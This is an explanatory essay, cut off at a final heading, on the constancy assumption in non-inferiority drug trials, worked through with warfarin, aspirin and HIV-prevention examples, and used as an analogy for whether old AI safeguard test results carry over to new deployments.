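# The constancy assumption and the reuse of AI safeguard test results in new deployments

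## Non-inferiority trials and the question they raise for AI safeguards

A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set amount. Most have no placebo group, so the investigators take the existing treatment's benefit from older trials and assume that it holds for their own patients. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar assumption when they offer an old safety test as evidence about a new product.

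A hypothetical company runs an English-language chatbot. Last year it added a filter, a second program that reads requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. Its testers made 1,000 attempts to get harmful answers with the filter off, and 400 succeeded. When they repeated the same attempts with the filter on, 20 succeeded. This year the company wants to use the same filter to protect an agent, a system that opens files, sends messages and runs code on a user's behalf, and the agent will serve customers in six languages. Can the company cite last year's figures as evidence that the filter will protect the agent?

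The company is invented, but there is some evidence for the worry. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), one openly available model gave no unsafe replies to 75 prompts in English and 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in five other languages. An old result may also be the best evidence a buyer has. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency that must choose a model for advising citizens but may have no suitable safety test for its language and field.

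A safeguard is a measure that reduces harmful outputs or actions of an AI system, such as the filter above or training that teaches a model to refuse. A red-team campaign is an organised attempt by people or programs to make a system produce harmful results. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also count the search for a system's limitations as red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a harmful result according to the scoring rule, here 40% without the filter and 2% with it. The safeguard effect is the difference between these rates, here 38 percentage points, measured for English chat and the attacks those testers happened to try. The deployment population is all the users, requests, languages, tools and attackers the system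 is exposed to in use.

People usually measure an attack success rate to learn about more than the attacks they tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of a probability across a population of attacks, much as the survival rate among trial patients is an estimate for patients in general. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions that the test did not include.

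Chouldechova and colleagues draw a medical parallel with trials that try to prove one treatment better than another. The company with the filter is in a different position because it wants to apply the earlier 38-point result to the agent without comparing the filter with no filter again.

Some researchers oppose reusing old safeguard test results in a new deployment. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of systems in which several AI agents interact, argues that only the test procedure transfers, and that the developer should rerun it in the new deployment to get new numbers. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends regular reassessment even without a new product, because attackers keep finding ways round safeguards that were adequate at launch. This is good advice when a developer can follow it. Medical researchers have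 had to work out what to do when they cannot retest an old treatment because doing so would mean leaving sick people untreated.

### Trials without a placebo group

The simplest test of a drug compares it with a placebo. Investigators randomly assign patients to one or the other, and if the patients on the drug do better by more than chance would explain, the drug works. This conclusion depends on almost nothing outside the trial.

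A placebo-controlled trial may require doctors to withhold an existing effective treatment. The standard American guidance on what to do instead is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a non-binding document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The FDA quotes an international guideline, ICH E10, under which a placebo is "generally inappropriate" where an available treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. There are occasional exceptions, such as when the standard treatment is so toxic that many patients have refused it. Where patients risk only discomfort, investigators may usually ask them to accept a placebo, provided they understand the alternatives and nobody pressures them.

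A trial with three groups (new drug, existing drug, placebo) would resolve most of the difficulties. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. The design may be defensible when a disease goes away on its own or progresses slowly, so that a short time on placebo does no lasting harm.

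Otherwise the investigators compare the new drug with an active control, the existing and proven treatment, and reach "better than placebo" by adding two comparisons. Write T, C and P for how well patients do on the test drug, the active control and placebo:

T − P = (T − C) + (C − P)

The new trial measures T − C. Investigators take the active control effect, C − P, from past trials in which patients received either the active control or a placebo. The European Medicines Agency describes the sum of the two as an indirect comparison with a "putative placebo arm", meaning a placebo group that the new trial does not include. Adding the terms is valid only if the active control is as effective in the new trial as it was in the old ones.

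No trial can show that two drugs are exactly equal, so the investigators fix a margin M in advance and test one hypothesis against another:

- H₀: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse than the active control by M or more)
- Hₐ: C − T < M (the new drug is worse by less than M, or not worse at all)

They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for C − T, which is roughly the range of differences compatible with the data. If the upper end of that range is below M, they reject H₀ and declare non-inferiority. Under this rule, a drug that is truly worse by exactly M passes about one time in forty.

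"Non-inferior" is a slightly misleading word for this result. If the whole interval lies above zero but below M, the trial has shown both that the new drug is worse than the active control and that it is non-inferior. The FDA warns that a successful trial will only rarely support calling the two drugs equivalent.

Patients may still have good reason to want such a drug, since it might have fewer side effects, cost less or be easier to take. Chen and Shi, in *Challenges and considerations in non-inferiority trials* (2025), use the example of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. One of the drugs causes nerve damage that builds up over six months of treatment, so investigators pooled six trials to find out whether three months would work nearly as well.

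### How large a loss the margin allows

The FDA distinguishes two values for the margin M. M1 is the whole effect that the active control is assumed to have in the new trial, based on past data. A new drug that falls short of the active control by less than M1 must be doing some good, since a drug that did nothing would fall short by the full amount. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, which is a clinical judgement and can never exceed M1. For drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes, M2 is usually half of M1, partly because a stricter margin would require impractically large trials.

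The approval of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, illustrates the two margins. The active control was an older clot-dissolving drug, streptokinase. Pooled placebo-controlled trials showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The FDA set M1 at 2.1 points, the lower and more cautious end of the 95% confidence interval. Clinicians decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

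If the upper end of the interval had been 1.5 points, between the two margins, the trial would still have shown that reteplase saved some lives, but not that it kept enough of streptokinase's benefit. The FDA is somewhat flexible when a trial narrowly misses M2, but it treats a failure to rule out M1 much like a placebo-controlled trial with no significant result.

Both readings depend on the trial having been able to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to detect a difference of a given size if one exists. In a non-inferiority trial, it means that the active control would have beaten placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group. Nobody can check this directly without a placebo group, so the FDA bases both M1 and the claim of assay sensitivity on historical evidence that the active control works, the similarity between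 the new trial and the old ones, and the quality of the new trial.

The historical evidence has to be consistent as well as favourable. By 1993 investigators had run six large placebo-controlled trials of aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin. In the other, which was the largest, 10.9% of patients died on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. Pooling all six, allowing for variation between them, gives a relative risk of death of 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes no effect. The FDA concluded that aspirin could not serve as the active control for a new drug's effect on mortality. The problem is general in some fields, such as depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain, where well-run trials of effective drugs often fail to separate the drug from placebo. Similar results for two drugs in a new trial may therefore not show whether either drug works.

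The constancy assumption is that the new trial is similar to the past trials. The features that the FDA wants investigators to compare include the patients and the rules for admitting them, the dose of the active control, the other treatments patients receive, how outcomes are defined and detected, and the method of analysis. Investigators can plan to match the past trials on all of these, but they often cannot judge how closely they did so until the new trial is over.

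### Why careless trials tend to pass

Careless work in a trial usually makes the difference between the groups look smaller. This makes a trial less likely to show that a drug beats placebo, but it makes a non-inferiority trial more likely to succeed.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a stroke on the active control, 14% on the new drug and 20% on no treatment, and that the non-inferiority margin is 3 percentage points. The new drug is 4 points worse than the control and ought to fail. Now suppose that 30% of the patients in each group stop taking their tablets at the start, so their risk returns to 20%. The stroke rate becomes 13% in the active control group (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20) and 15.8% in the new-drug group (0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 20). The difference is now only 2.8 points, so the drug will pass if the trial is large enough.

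Other problems can have the same effect as missed tablets. The FDA also lists vague entry criteria, poor measurement, errors in handing out the assigned treatment, high drop-out, and other medicines whose effects overlap with those of the drugs in the trial. As the European Medicines Agency points out, even unsystematic mistakes, which favour neither drug, can make two treatments look more alike than they are, and investigators usually cannot tell afterwards by how much.

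Investigators normally count all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who never took the drug, because dropping such patients could upset the balance that randomization created. In a trial against placebo this precaution is conservative, since it dilutes a real benefit. Chen and Shi caution that in a non-inferiority trial the same dilution favours the new drug.

In the extreme case, neither drug has any effect on the patients in the trial, and the two groups have the same outcomes. Similar results can therefore mean that both drugs worked or that neither did, and American regulations have since 1985 required the trial report to explain why the drugs should be believed to have worked. Red-team campaigns have the same problem, because if the attackers are too weak to break any filter, every filter will look equally good.

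### Warfarin and ximelagatran

The FDA works through one example in full, a trial named SPORTIF V that compared the drug ximelagatran with warfarin, the active control. Both drugs were meant to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, which cause a stroke if they travel to the brain. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes, but doctors must monitor the patient's blood and keep adjusting the dose. Ximelagatran was expected to give similar protection at a fixed dose without that monitoring.

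Warfarin was tested against placebo in six trials published between 1989 and 1993. The rates in the table are strokes and similar clotting events per 100 patient-years, and a risk ratio below 1 means the risk was lower with warfarin.

| Trial | Rate on warfarin | Rate on placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 2.18 | 5.28 | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.89) |
| BAATAF | 0.62 | 2.99 | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.72) |
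| EAFT | 4.14 | 13.3 | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.51) |
| CAFA | 2.95 | 4.56 | 0.65 (0.26 to 1.64) |
| SPAF I | 3.08 | 8.20 | 0.38 (0.17 to 0.84) |
| SPINAF | 1.84 | 4.97 | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.79) |

Five of the six trials show a clear benefit. The exception, CAFA, stopped early because other trials had already reported good results. EAFT enrolled only patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke, which probably explains its very high event rate on placebo. Its risk ratio is still close to most of the others. The FDA found that "relatively reassuring", since it suggests that warfarin prevents a similar share of strokes in patients with quite different levels of risk.

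Pooling the six trials with a method that lets the true effect vary between trials gives a relative risk of 0.361 (95% interval 0.248 to 0.527). The best estimate is that warfarin prevents 64% of strokes. To set the margin, the FDA used the cautious end of the interval, 0.527, which means warfarin prevents 47% of strokes.

If patients on warfarin have 0.527 times the stroke rate of patients on placebo, then patients on placebo have 1/0.527 = 1.898 times the rate of patients on warfarin. A drug with no effect would have the same ratio against warfarin, so M1 is 1.898. Ximelagatran's ratio had to be reliably below that to show that the drug had any effect.

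The FDA set M2 to preserve half of warfarin's effect. Because ratios combine by multiplication, it halved M1 on the logarithmic scale, which is the same as taking the square root. M1 was 1.898, so M2 is 1.378.

SPORTIF V followed 3,922 patients at 409 North American sites and recorded 88 strokes and related events. The rate was 1.6% a year on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin, and the FDA puts the relative risk at 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12. Ximelagatran failed both tests because the upper end of that interval is above both M1 and M2.

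We can estimate ximelagatran's stroke rate relative to placebo by multiplying its rate relative to warfarin by warfarin's rate relative to placebo. The best estimates give 1.39 × 0.361 = 0.50, so the drug probably prevents about half of all strokes. The cautious figures give 2.12 × 0.527 = 1.12, or 12% more strokes than with no treatment. The trial did not show that ximelagatran is useless, but with only 88 events it could not rule that out to the standard the FDA had set.

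The SPORTIF V investigators themselves declared success. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* (2005) used a margin of 2 percentage points a year and reported a difference of 0.45 points, with an interval that ended at 1.03, well within the margin. But the rate on warfarin was 1.2% a year, so a 2-point margin would allow 3.2% on ximelagatran. That is about 2.7 times as high, which is far looser than an M1 of 1.898. Whether SPORTIF V alone showed non-inferiority therefore depended on the choice of margin. Its stroke rates favoured warfarin, but those in a sister trial, SPORTIF III, favoured ximelagatran. *Prevention of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation* gives the SPORTIF III rates as 1.6% a year on ximelagatran and 2.3% on warfarin, a gap that chance could explain. Taken together, the two trials made a respectable case for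 the drug's efficacy.

Both margins depended on an assumption about how much warfarin was helping the patients in SPORTIF V. These patients differed in some respects from those in the six older trials; for example, 81% had a history of high blood pressure, against 32% to 55% in the older trials. The relative risk of 1.39 came from the SPORTIF V patients, but the 0.361, and the upper limit of 0.527 that fixed M1 and M2, came from the earlier patients, about a decade before. Nobody in SPORTIF V took a placebo, so the trial did not measure warfarin's effect against placebo in its own 3,922 patients.

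## What the constancy assumption says and why it fails

Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, write the constancy assumption as an equation. Let γ_CP stand for the effect of the active control against placebo in the target population, the people from whom the new trial recruits. Let γ_CP,H stand for its effect in the historical trials. Constancy means that

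γ_CP = γ_CP,H

The historical effect depends partly on how the old trials gave the drug and how reliably their patients took it. The equation can therefore be false even if the drug acts on the body exactly as it always has.

The same authors measure departures from constancy with the relative effect deviation:

λ = (γ_CP − γ_CP,H) / γ_CP,H

A λ of zero means constancy, a negative λ means the effect has shrunk, and a λ of −1 means it has disappeared. When the effect is a ratio, the formula uses its logarithm. Warfarin's pooled risk ratio was 0.361, which has a logarithm of −1.02. If λ were −0.25, the logarithm would be −0.76 and the risk ratio 0.47, so warfarin would prevent 53% of strokes instead of 64%.

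### Three versions of the assumption

Trials usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between people assigned to the drug and people assigned to placebo, whether or not they take it. He, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing the intention-to-treat effect of an active control against placebo*, call it "in general implausible" that this effect stays the same from one trial to the next. They separate the usual assumption from two more detailed ones:

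- Equal average effects: the intention-to-treat effect, averaged over everyone in the trial, is the same in the new trial as in the old one. This is the constancy assumption in its ordinary sense.
- Conditional constancy: the intention-to-treat effect is the same for people who share measured characteristics such as age or severity of disease, though the mix of people may change.
- Equal effects of the treatment taken: people who share measured characteristics benefit equally from actually taking the drug, though the proportion who take it may change.

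Suppose an old trial found that a drug prevented 2 deaths per 100 patients with mild disease and 10 per 100 with severe disease. Half the patients had severe disease, and 80% of each group took their tablets. The table compares that trial with two possible new ones.

| Trial | Deaths prevented per 100, mild | Deaths prevented per 100, severe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trial: 50% severe, 80% take the drug | 2 | 10 | 6 |
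| New trial: 10% severe, 80% take the drug | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| New trial: 10% severe, 50% take the drug | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.75 |

Conditional constancy holds in the middle row because mild and severe patients each benefit as much as before. The average effect has still fallen by more than half because there are fewer severe patients. An investigator who knew the new mix of patients could calculate the new average effect from the old trial's results.

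In the last row, conditional constancy fails too, because only half of the patients now take the drug. Taking it still prevents 2.5 deaths per 100 mild patients (2 divided by 0.8) and 12.5 per 100 severe patients. To get the right answer, the investigator needs to know both the new mix of patients and the new rate of tablet-taking.

This arithmetic goes wrong if some unmeasured characteristic changes both how much people benefit from the drug and how likely they are to take it when assigned to it. A characteristic that changes the size of an effect is called an effect modifier. He and colleagues give the example of a family of colorectal cancer drugs whose benefit depends strongly on whether the tumour has the normal or the mutated form of the KRAS gene. If the old trial did not record KRAS status, its investigators cannot match patients on it. The arithmetic might still work if the gene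 does not affect who keeps taking the drug.

Conditional constancy is easiest to defend when two trials are very similar. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026) uses data from the PHOENIX trial to estimate how the psoriasis drug etanercept would have compared with placebo in the ACCEPT trial. Both trials included a third drug, ustekinumab, which links them. The analysis assumes that patients respond alike if they match on many characteristics, including age, sex, the extent of their psoriasis, smoking, diabetes and earlier treatments. It also requires the relevant combinations of characteristics to occur in both trials, and it assumes that simply being in one trial rather than the other has a negligible effect. That last assumption is reasonable here because the two trials had nearly identical protocols, but few pairs of trials are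 so well matched.

### Ratios and differences

An effect can be constant on one scale and not on another. In EAFT, the warfarin trial in high-risk patients, patients had 13.3 events per 100 patient-years on placebo and 4.14 on warfarin. In SPINAF, where no patients had a history of stroke, the rates were 4.97 and 1.84. The risk ratios are close, at 0.31 and 0.37, but the absolute differences are 9.2 and 3.1 events per 100 patient-years.

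Using the EAFT ratio to predict the rate on warfarin in SPINAF gives 0.31 × 4.97 = 1.5, not far from the actual 1.84. Using the EAFT difference instead gives 4.97 − 9.2, which is less than zero.

Whenever the risk without treatment changes and the drug has any effect, the risk ratio and the risk difference cannot both stay the same, so anyone who assumes constancy has to say which measure is constant.

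The FDA generally prefers ratios for trials that count events such as deaths and heart attacks. In its experience, relative risks and hazard ratios seem to be more stable than absolute differences when background rates differ between populations. Streptokinase, the active control in the reteplase trial, is an example. The death rate in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials was falling over time as care improved. Even if the drug went on preventing the same share of deaths, it would save fewer lives per 100 patients, and a margin of 2.1 percentage points would become too generous.

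The FDA therefore switched to relative risks for later clot-dissolving drugs. For tenecteplase, the active control was alteplase, which reduced the risk of death by at least 22% compared with placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase had to reduce the risk by at least 11%, so its death rate could be at most 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times alteplase's. The trial put the upper limit of this ratio at 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

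This preference for ratios is a rule of thumb drawn largely from cardiovascular trials. Antibiotic trials usually set their margins as differences, commonly 10 to 15 percentage points, because antibiotics tend to have very large effects compared with no treatment. The FDA also allows for clinical interpretation and past experience with the outcome.

Some ratios are more likely than others to hold in a new population. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026), which applies its methods to hormone treatment for breast cancer, found that risk ratios carried over once the analysis accounted properly for differences in how much patients benefit. Hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events occur among people who have not yet had one, could fail to carry over simply because the populations differed in characteristics that strongly predict how patients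 will do. High-risk patients tend to have their events early, and they do so faster on placebo, so the patients still at risk in the placebo group are increasingly the low-risk ones. This pulls the overall hazard ratio towards 1 by an amount that depends on the mix of patients, even if the drug helps every type of patient equally.

### Aspirin after a heart attack

The FDA's aspirin example shows a relative risk that did not stay put. These are the six placebo-controlled trials that made aspirin unusable as an active control for mortality:

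| Trial | Year | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC-1 | 1974 | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.74 (0.52 to 1.05) |
| CDP | 1976 | 5.8% | 8.3% | 0.70 (0.48 to 1.01) |
| GASP | 1978 | 10.1% | 12.3% | 0.82 (0.53 to 1.28) |
| MRC-2 | 1979 | 12.2% | 14.8% | 0.83 (0.65 to 1.05) |
| PARIS | 1980 | 10.5% | 12.8% | 0.82 (0.59 to 1.13) |
| AMIS | 1980 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 1.12 (0.94 to 1.33) |

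The FDA observes that aspirin's benefit appears to diminish over the years. Much of that impression comes from one trial, AMIS. The other five trials have relative risks between 0.70 and 0.83, differences that chance could easily explain. AMIS enrolled about two-fifths of all the patients, and its result differs from the others' average by more than chance would readily explain (p ≤ 0.005).

The FDA says that excluding AMIS in order to use aspirin as an active control would be invalid without a clinical or scientific reason, and the difference between its results and those of the other trials is not one. With AMIS included, the pooled confidence interval leaves no effect from which to set a noninferiority margin, so a new drug would have to be shown to be better than aspirin.

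Changing the outcome to death or another heart attack helps only a little. The pooled relative risk is then about 0.8, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.0, which leaves a margin so close to zero that the trial would have to be unrealistically large. In AMIS, the largest of the earlier trials, the relative risk was 0.97. The FDA adds that it would be hard to rely on a margin that the largest trial did not support, even if the pooled interval had ruled out the possibility of no effect.

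### What changes between trials

Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, regards constancy as the most important challenge in designing these trials and says that investigators usually cannot fully establish it. One of his examples concerns the mix of patients. Suppose the antibiotic vancomycin once cured far more infections than no treatment did, but many patients now carry bacteria that resist it. A new antibiotic that also fails against those bacteria will look as good as vancomycin in these patients.

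A different mix of patients can also make it hard to decide which old trials to use. One trial compared the drug hirudin with heparin in patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. About 4% of these patients died of cardiovascular causes or had a new heart attack within seven days. Of the six older trials of heparin, one contributed two-thirds of all the events and had an event rate of 29%, so its patients or its methods must have been very different. Including it makes the constancy assumption less plausible, but leaving it out makes the estimate of heparin's effect much less precise. Fleming also worries that the people making this choice will already know the results.

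Background treatment changes as medicine improves. Several trials showed that ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, reduced deaths from heart failure in patients who were also taking diuretics and often digoxin. Since then, doctors have added beta blockers and spironolactone to the standard treatment. The FDA says nobody knows whether the effect persists in patients who also take the newer drugs.

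A drug's measured effect depends on which events a trial counts, because the drug may prevent some and not others. Suppose 10% of patients on placebo and 5% on the active control have a serious heart attack, a ratio of 0.5. If a new trial also counts minor events that the drug does not prevent, and another 10% of patients in each group have one, the rates become 20% and 15% and the ratio rises to 0.75. The warfarin trials counted different events. Some had only strokes caused by clots as their main outcome, while EAFT's included deaths from vascular disease and non-fatal heart attacks. The FDA allows a new trial to use a different outcome if the old data are good enough to recalculate the effect for it. But investigators may not search through possible outcomes for the one with the largest historical effect.

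Differences in dose can also undermine the constancy assumption. Doctors adjust the warfarin dose to reach a target range on a clotting test. In the older trials, that range varied from 1.4–2.8 in SPINAF to 2.8–4.2 in AFASAK. SPORTIF V used 2–3, roughly in the middle. Doctors may also have become better at reaching the target since the older trials.

Matching on dose can serve as an excuse for choosing favourable data, even though it sounds like good practice. Fleming describes a trial of pemetrexed against docetaxel in lung cancer. Two older trials had compared docetaxel, at two doses, with other care in nearly 600 patients. The designers of the new trial used only one of the four comparisons and so excluded five-sixths of the patients, presumably because the new trial used only the lower dose and because some control patients in the older trials had received other cancer drugs that might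 have helped them. Fleming points out that including the excluded patients would also have made docetaxel, and therefore pemetrexed, look much less effective.

Several of these changes can happen at once. REPLACE-2, a trial of nearly 6,000 patients having narrowed heart arteries opened, compared the blood thinner bivalirudin with glycoprotein IIb/IIIa inhibitors. In two earlier trials, those inhibitors had reduced the odds of death, heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure by 45%. REPLACE-2 had more low-risk patients than the earlier trials, and it differed in supporting treatment, with higher doses of heparin. It also required only a single raised blood test to count a heart attack, and it counted urgent procedures on any artery, while the earlier trials counted only those on the treated artery. Nobody can tell from these differences how far the inhibitors' effect in REPLACE-2 was from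 45%, or even be sure whether it was larger or smaller.

### Adherence and the HPTN 084 trial

Adherence, meaning whether people take the treatment as prescribed, can change an intention-to-treat effect more than any of the factors above. For example, a daily tablet containing tenofovir and emtricitabine can protect people from HIV, but many women in sub-Saharan Africa face stigma, judgement and even violence for taking it. HPTN 084 therefore compared the tablet with cabotegravir, an injection given every eight weeks, in 3,224 women in seven African countries. Women assigned to the tablet had 1.86 infections per 100 person-years, compared with 0.20 among those assigned to the injection.

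The injection was clearly better than the tablet, but how much better either was than nothing depended on the tablet's effect against placebo, which varied widely across three historical trials. The tablet worked well in Partners PrEP, where women assigned to it had 0.95 infections per 100 person-years. In both FEM-PrEP and VOICE, the rate on the tablet was 4.7, against 5.0 and 4.6 respectively on placebo, so assigning women to the tablet had almost no effect. An editorial that He and colleagues quote lists several possible reasons for the conflicting results and calls adherence the most important.

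He and colleagues chose Partners PrEP as their historical trial because its infection rate on the tablet was closest to that in HPTN 084. All of the women in Partners PrEP had partners living with HIV, so the analysis covers only the 1,139 women in HPTN 084 whose partners had HIV or an unknown status. The two groups were still quite different:

| | Partners PrEP women | HPTN 084 women in the analysis |
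|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 33.5 | 26.3 |
| Completed secondary school | 6.3% | 46.3% |
| Not employed | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| Chlamydia at the start | 1.1% | 16.3% |

Adherence also differed. In Partners PrEP, 80.5% of people assigned to the tablet reported taking at least four-fifths of their pills, compared with 52.4% in HPTN 084. Blood tests in HPTN 084 found drug levels consistent with daily use in only 812 of 1,939 samples. He and colleagues concluded that neither constancy of the average effect nor conditional constancy was likely to hold.

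They relied instead on the assumption of equal effects of the treatment taken. The method has three steps:

1. In Partners PrEP, estimate how much assignment to the tablet reduced infections among women of a given age, education, employment status and history of sexually transmitted infections. Divide this by how much assignment increased tablet-taking among the same women. The result is the effect of actually taking the tablet.
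2. Multiply that effect by the rate of tablet-taking among similar women in HPTN 084.
3. Average the results over the women in HPTN 084.

In the main estimate, assignment to the tablet prevented 3.9 infections per 100 person-years in HPTN 084, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 9.7. This assumes that no one in a hypothetical placebo group would have obtained the tablet elsewhere. If 10% had done so, the estimate would fall to 3.1. A second, more precise method gave 3.1 infections prevented with no outside use and 1.8 with 10% outside use, and the interval around 1.8 just reaches zero. He and colleagues also dropped the assumption that no unmeasured characteristic affects both benefit and tablet-taking in Partners PrEP. The result was then a range, from 2.5 to 3.6 infections prevented, instead of a single number.

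Adding the main estimate to the observed infection rate implies that women on placebo would have had 6.5 infections per 100 person-years, compared with 3.7 under plain constancy. So the adjusted benefit of the tablet was larger than the historical one, even though fewer women took it. This is probably because the younger women in HPTN 084, who had higher rates of other infections, were at greater risk of HIV, which left more infections for the tablet to prevent. The higher risk would have increased the absolute effect by more than the lower adherence reduced it.

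He and colleagues argue that 3.7 is a serious underestimate and that 6.5 agrees reasonably well with the placebo groups of FEM-PrEP and VOICE. But the rates in those groups, 5.0 and 4.6, are both nearer to 3.7 than to 6.5, which weakens the comparison. The interval around 6.5, from 3.1 to 12.4, also includes the figure from plain constancy. Only 13 women in Partners PrEP had chlamydia at the start, compared with 186 in HPTN 084, so the adjustment for that infection was based on very little data. When the analysis left out women who tested positive for chlamydia, gonorrhoea or trichomonas, the implied placebo rate fell to 5.5.

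The conclusion about cabotegravir is more robust. The drug prevented about 95% of infections, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. There were so few infections among people given the injection that the percentage would be high under any of these placebo rates.

### What a trial without placebo can check

No analysis of a trial without a placebo group can verify constancy, because different values of the active control effect would produce the same data. The stroke rate on warfarin in SPORTIF V was 1.2% a year. Untreated patients would have had a rate of about 3.3% if warfarin was still preventing 64% of strokes, and 1.5% if it was preventing only 20%. The investigators would have recorded the same 88 events in either case. Enrolling more patients would have made the comparison between the two drugs more precise but would not have shown which percentage was correct. The FDA describes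 this uncertainty as scientific and "largely unquantifiable".

Investigators can still look for signs that the constancy assumption fails. The European Medicines Agency expects them to compare the new trial with the old ones on how patients taking the active control fared, and on the characteristics that predict the outcome or the benefit of treatment. It also expects them to compare how often patients departed from the protocol, stopped treatment or started other medicines, and how much data is missing. The agency wants the plan for these checks in the trial protocol, before anyone has seen the results. If the active control performs differently from what the investigators assumed, the margin may no longer be appropriate.

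Such checks can raise doubts more easily than they can remove them. The 1.2% rate on warfarin in SPORTIF V falls within the range of the six older trials, but that range is wide, from 0.62% to 4.14%. The rate is also fairly low for patients who seem to have been less healthy than most of those in the older trials. About 41% were over 65 with coronary artery disease, compared with at most 17% in any older trial, though the definitions may have differed. Warfarin may have been working especially well, or better care may have lowered everyone's risk of stroke, with warfarin contributing less than before. The rate on warfarin alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

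Some causes of failure are easier to check than constancy itself. The blood samples in HPTN 084 gave direct evidence about adherence, and a laboratory can test whether bacteria resist vancomycin. Consistent results in the historical trials are also reassuring, although for warfarin that evidence ends in 1993.

The European Medicines Agency says a placebo group may be necessary when an active control's effect has varied a great deal. If investigators cannot use one, the remaining option may be to show that the new drug is better than the active control. HPTN 084 showed this for cabotegravir, so the evidence that the drug works does not depend on constancy. However, estimating how many infections it prevents still requires an assumption about the missing placebo group.

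## What a wrong assumption costs, and how margins allow for it

*COVID-19 vaccine trials* (Fleming, Krause, Nason and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of how the constancy assumption can fail. In the example, an existing vaccine has an efficacy of 95% over two months but 88% over six. Its placebo-controlled trial lasted two months, but a trial comparing it with a new vaccine will last six.

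The drop in efficacy from 95% to 88% more than doubles the share of cases that the vaccine fails to prevent, from 5% to 12%. On the logarithmic scale, the effect shrinks by more than a quarter, from −3.00 to −2.12, so the relative effect deviation λ is −0.29.

Suppose the investigators want the new vaccine to keep half of the existing vaccine's effect on that scale. They believe that people given the existing vaccine have 0.05 times as many cases as people given placebo, so they allow the new vaccine up to 1/√0.05 = 4.47 times as many cases as the existing one. A vaccine at that limit would have 4.47 × 0.05 = 0.22 times as many cases as placebo, an efficacy of 78%. Over six months, though, the correct figure for the existing vaccine is 0.12, so a vaccine at the same limit would have 4.47 × 0.12 = 0.54 times as many cases as placebo, an efficacy of 46%. It could pass even if every measurement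 in the trial were correct.

### Two ways to combine the old and new data

The method of analysis partly determines how often a mistake like this leads to a wrong conclusion. The synthesis method adds the old and new estimates and calculates one confidence interval for the sum. The fixed-margin method first turns the old data into a margin and then tests the new data against it. Its usual form, the 95-95 method, uses one 95% interval to set the margin and another to analyse the new trial.

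The FDA works with logarithms of risk ratios, so a negative number means fewer strokes with the first drug named. The logarithm was 0.329 for ximelagatran against warfarin, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.216. For warfarin against placebo it was −1.02 (standard error 0.154). The two logarithms add up to −0.691, which corresponds to the risk ratio of 0.50 estimated earlier for ximelagatran against placebo.

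Write SE_H for the standard error from the historical trials and SE_N for the one from the new trial. The two methods in effect attach different standard errors to the same sum:

- Synthesis: √(SE_H² + SE_N²) = √(0.154² + 0.216²) = 0.265
- 95-95: SE_H + SE_N = 0.154 + 0.216 = 0.370

The first formula is the usual way to add two independent estimates, whose errors will sometimes cancel. The second always gives a larger result. The 95-95 method uses the unfavourable end of both the old interval and the new one, as if both estimates had erred in the drug's favour by chance.

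Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a test statistic, and the drug succeeds if the statistic is below −1.96. The FDA tested whether ximelagatran kept at least half of warfarin's effect, which means adding only half of the −1.02 and counting only half of its standard error:

- Synthesis: (0.329 − 0.51) / √(0.216² + 0.077²) = −0.181 / 0.229 = −0.789
- 95-95: (0.329 − 0.51) / (0.216 + 0.077) = −0.181 / 0.293 = −0.618

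Ximelagatran falls well short under both methods, but they give different answers to the easier question of whether it is better than placebo. If we use the whole of warfarin's effect, the statistic is −0.691 / 0.265 = −2.60 for synthesis and −0.691 / 0.370 = −1.87 for 95-95. An investigator using synthesis would therefore conclude that ximelagatran works, while one using 95-95 would conclude that the trial had not shown this.

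### How often a useless drug would pass

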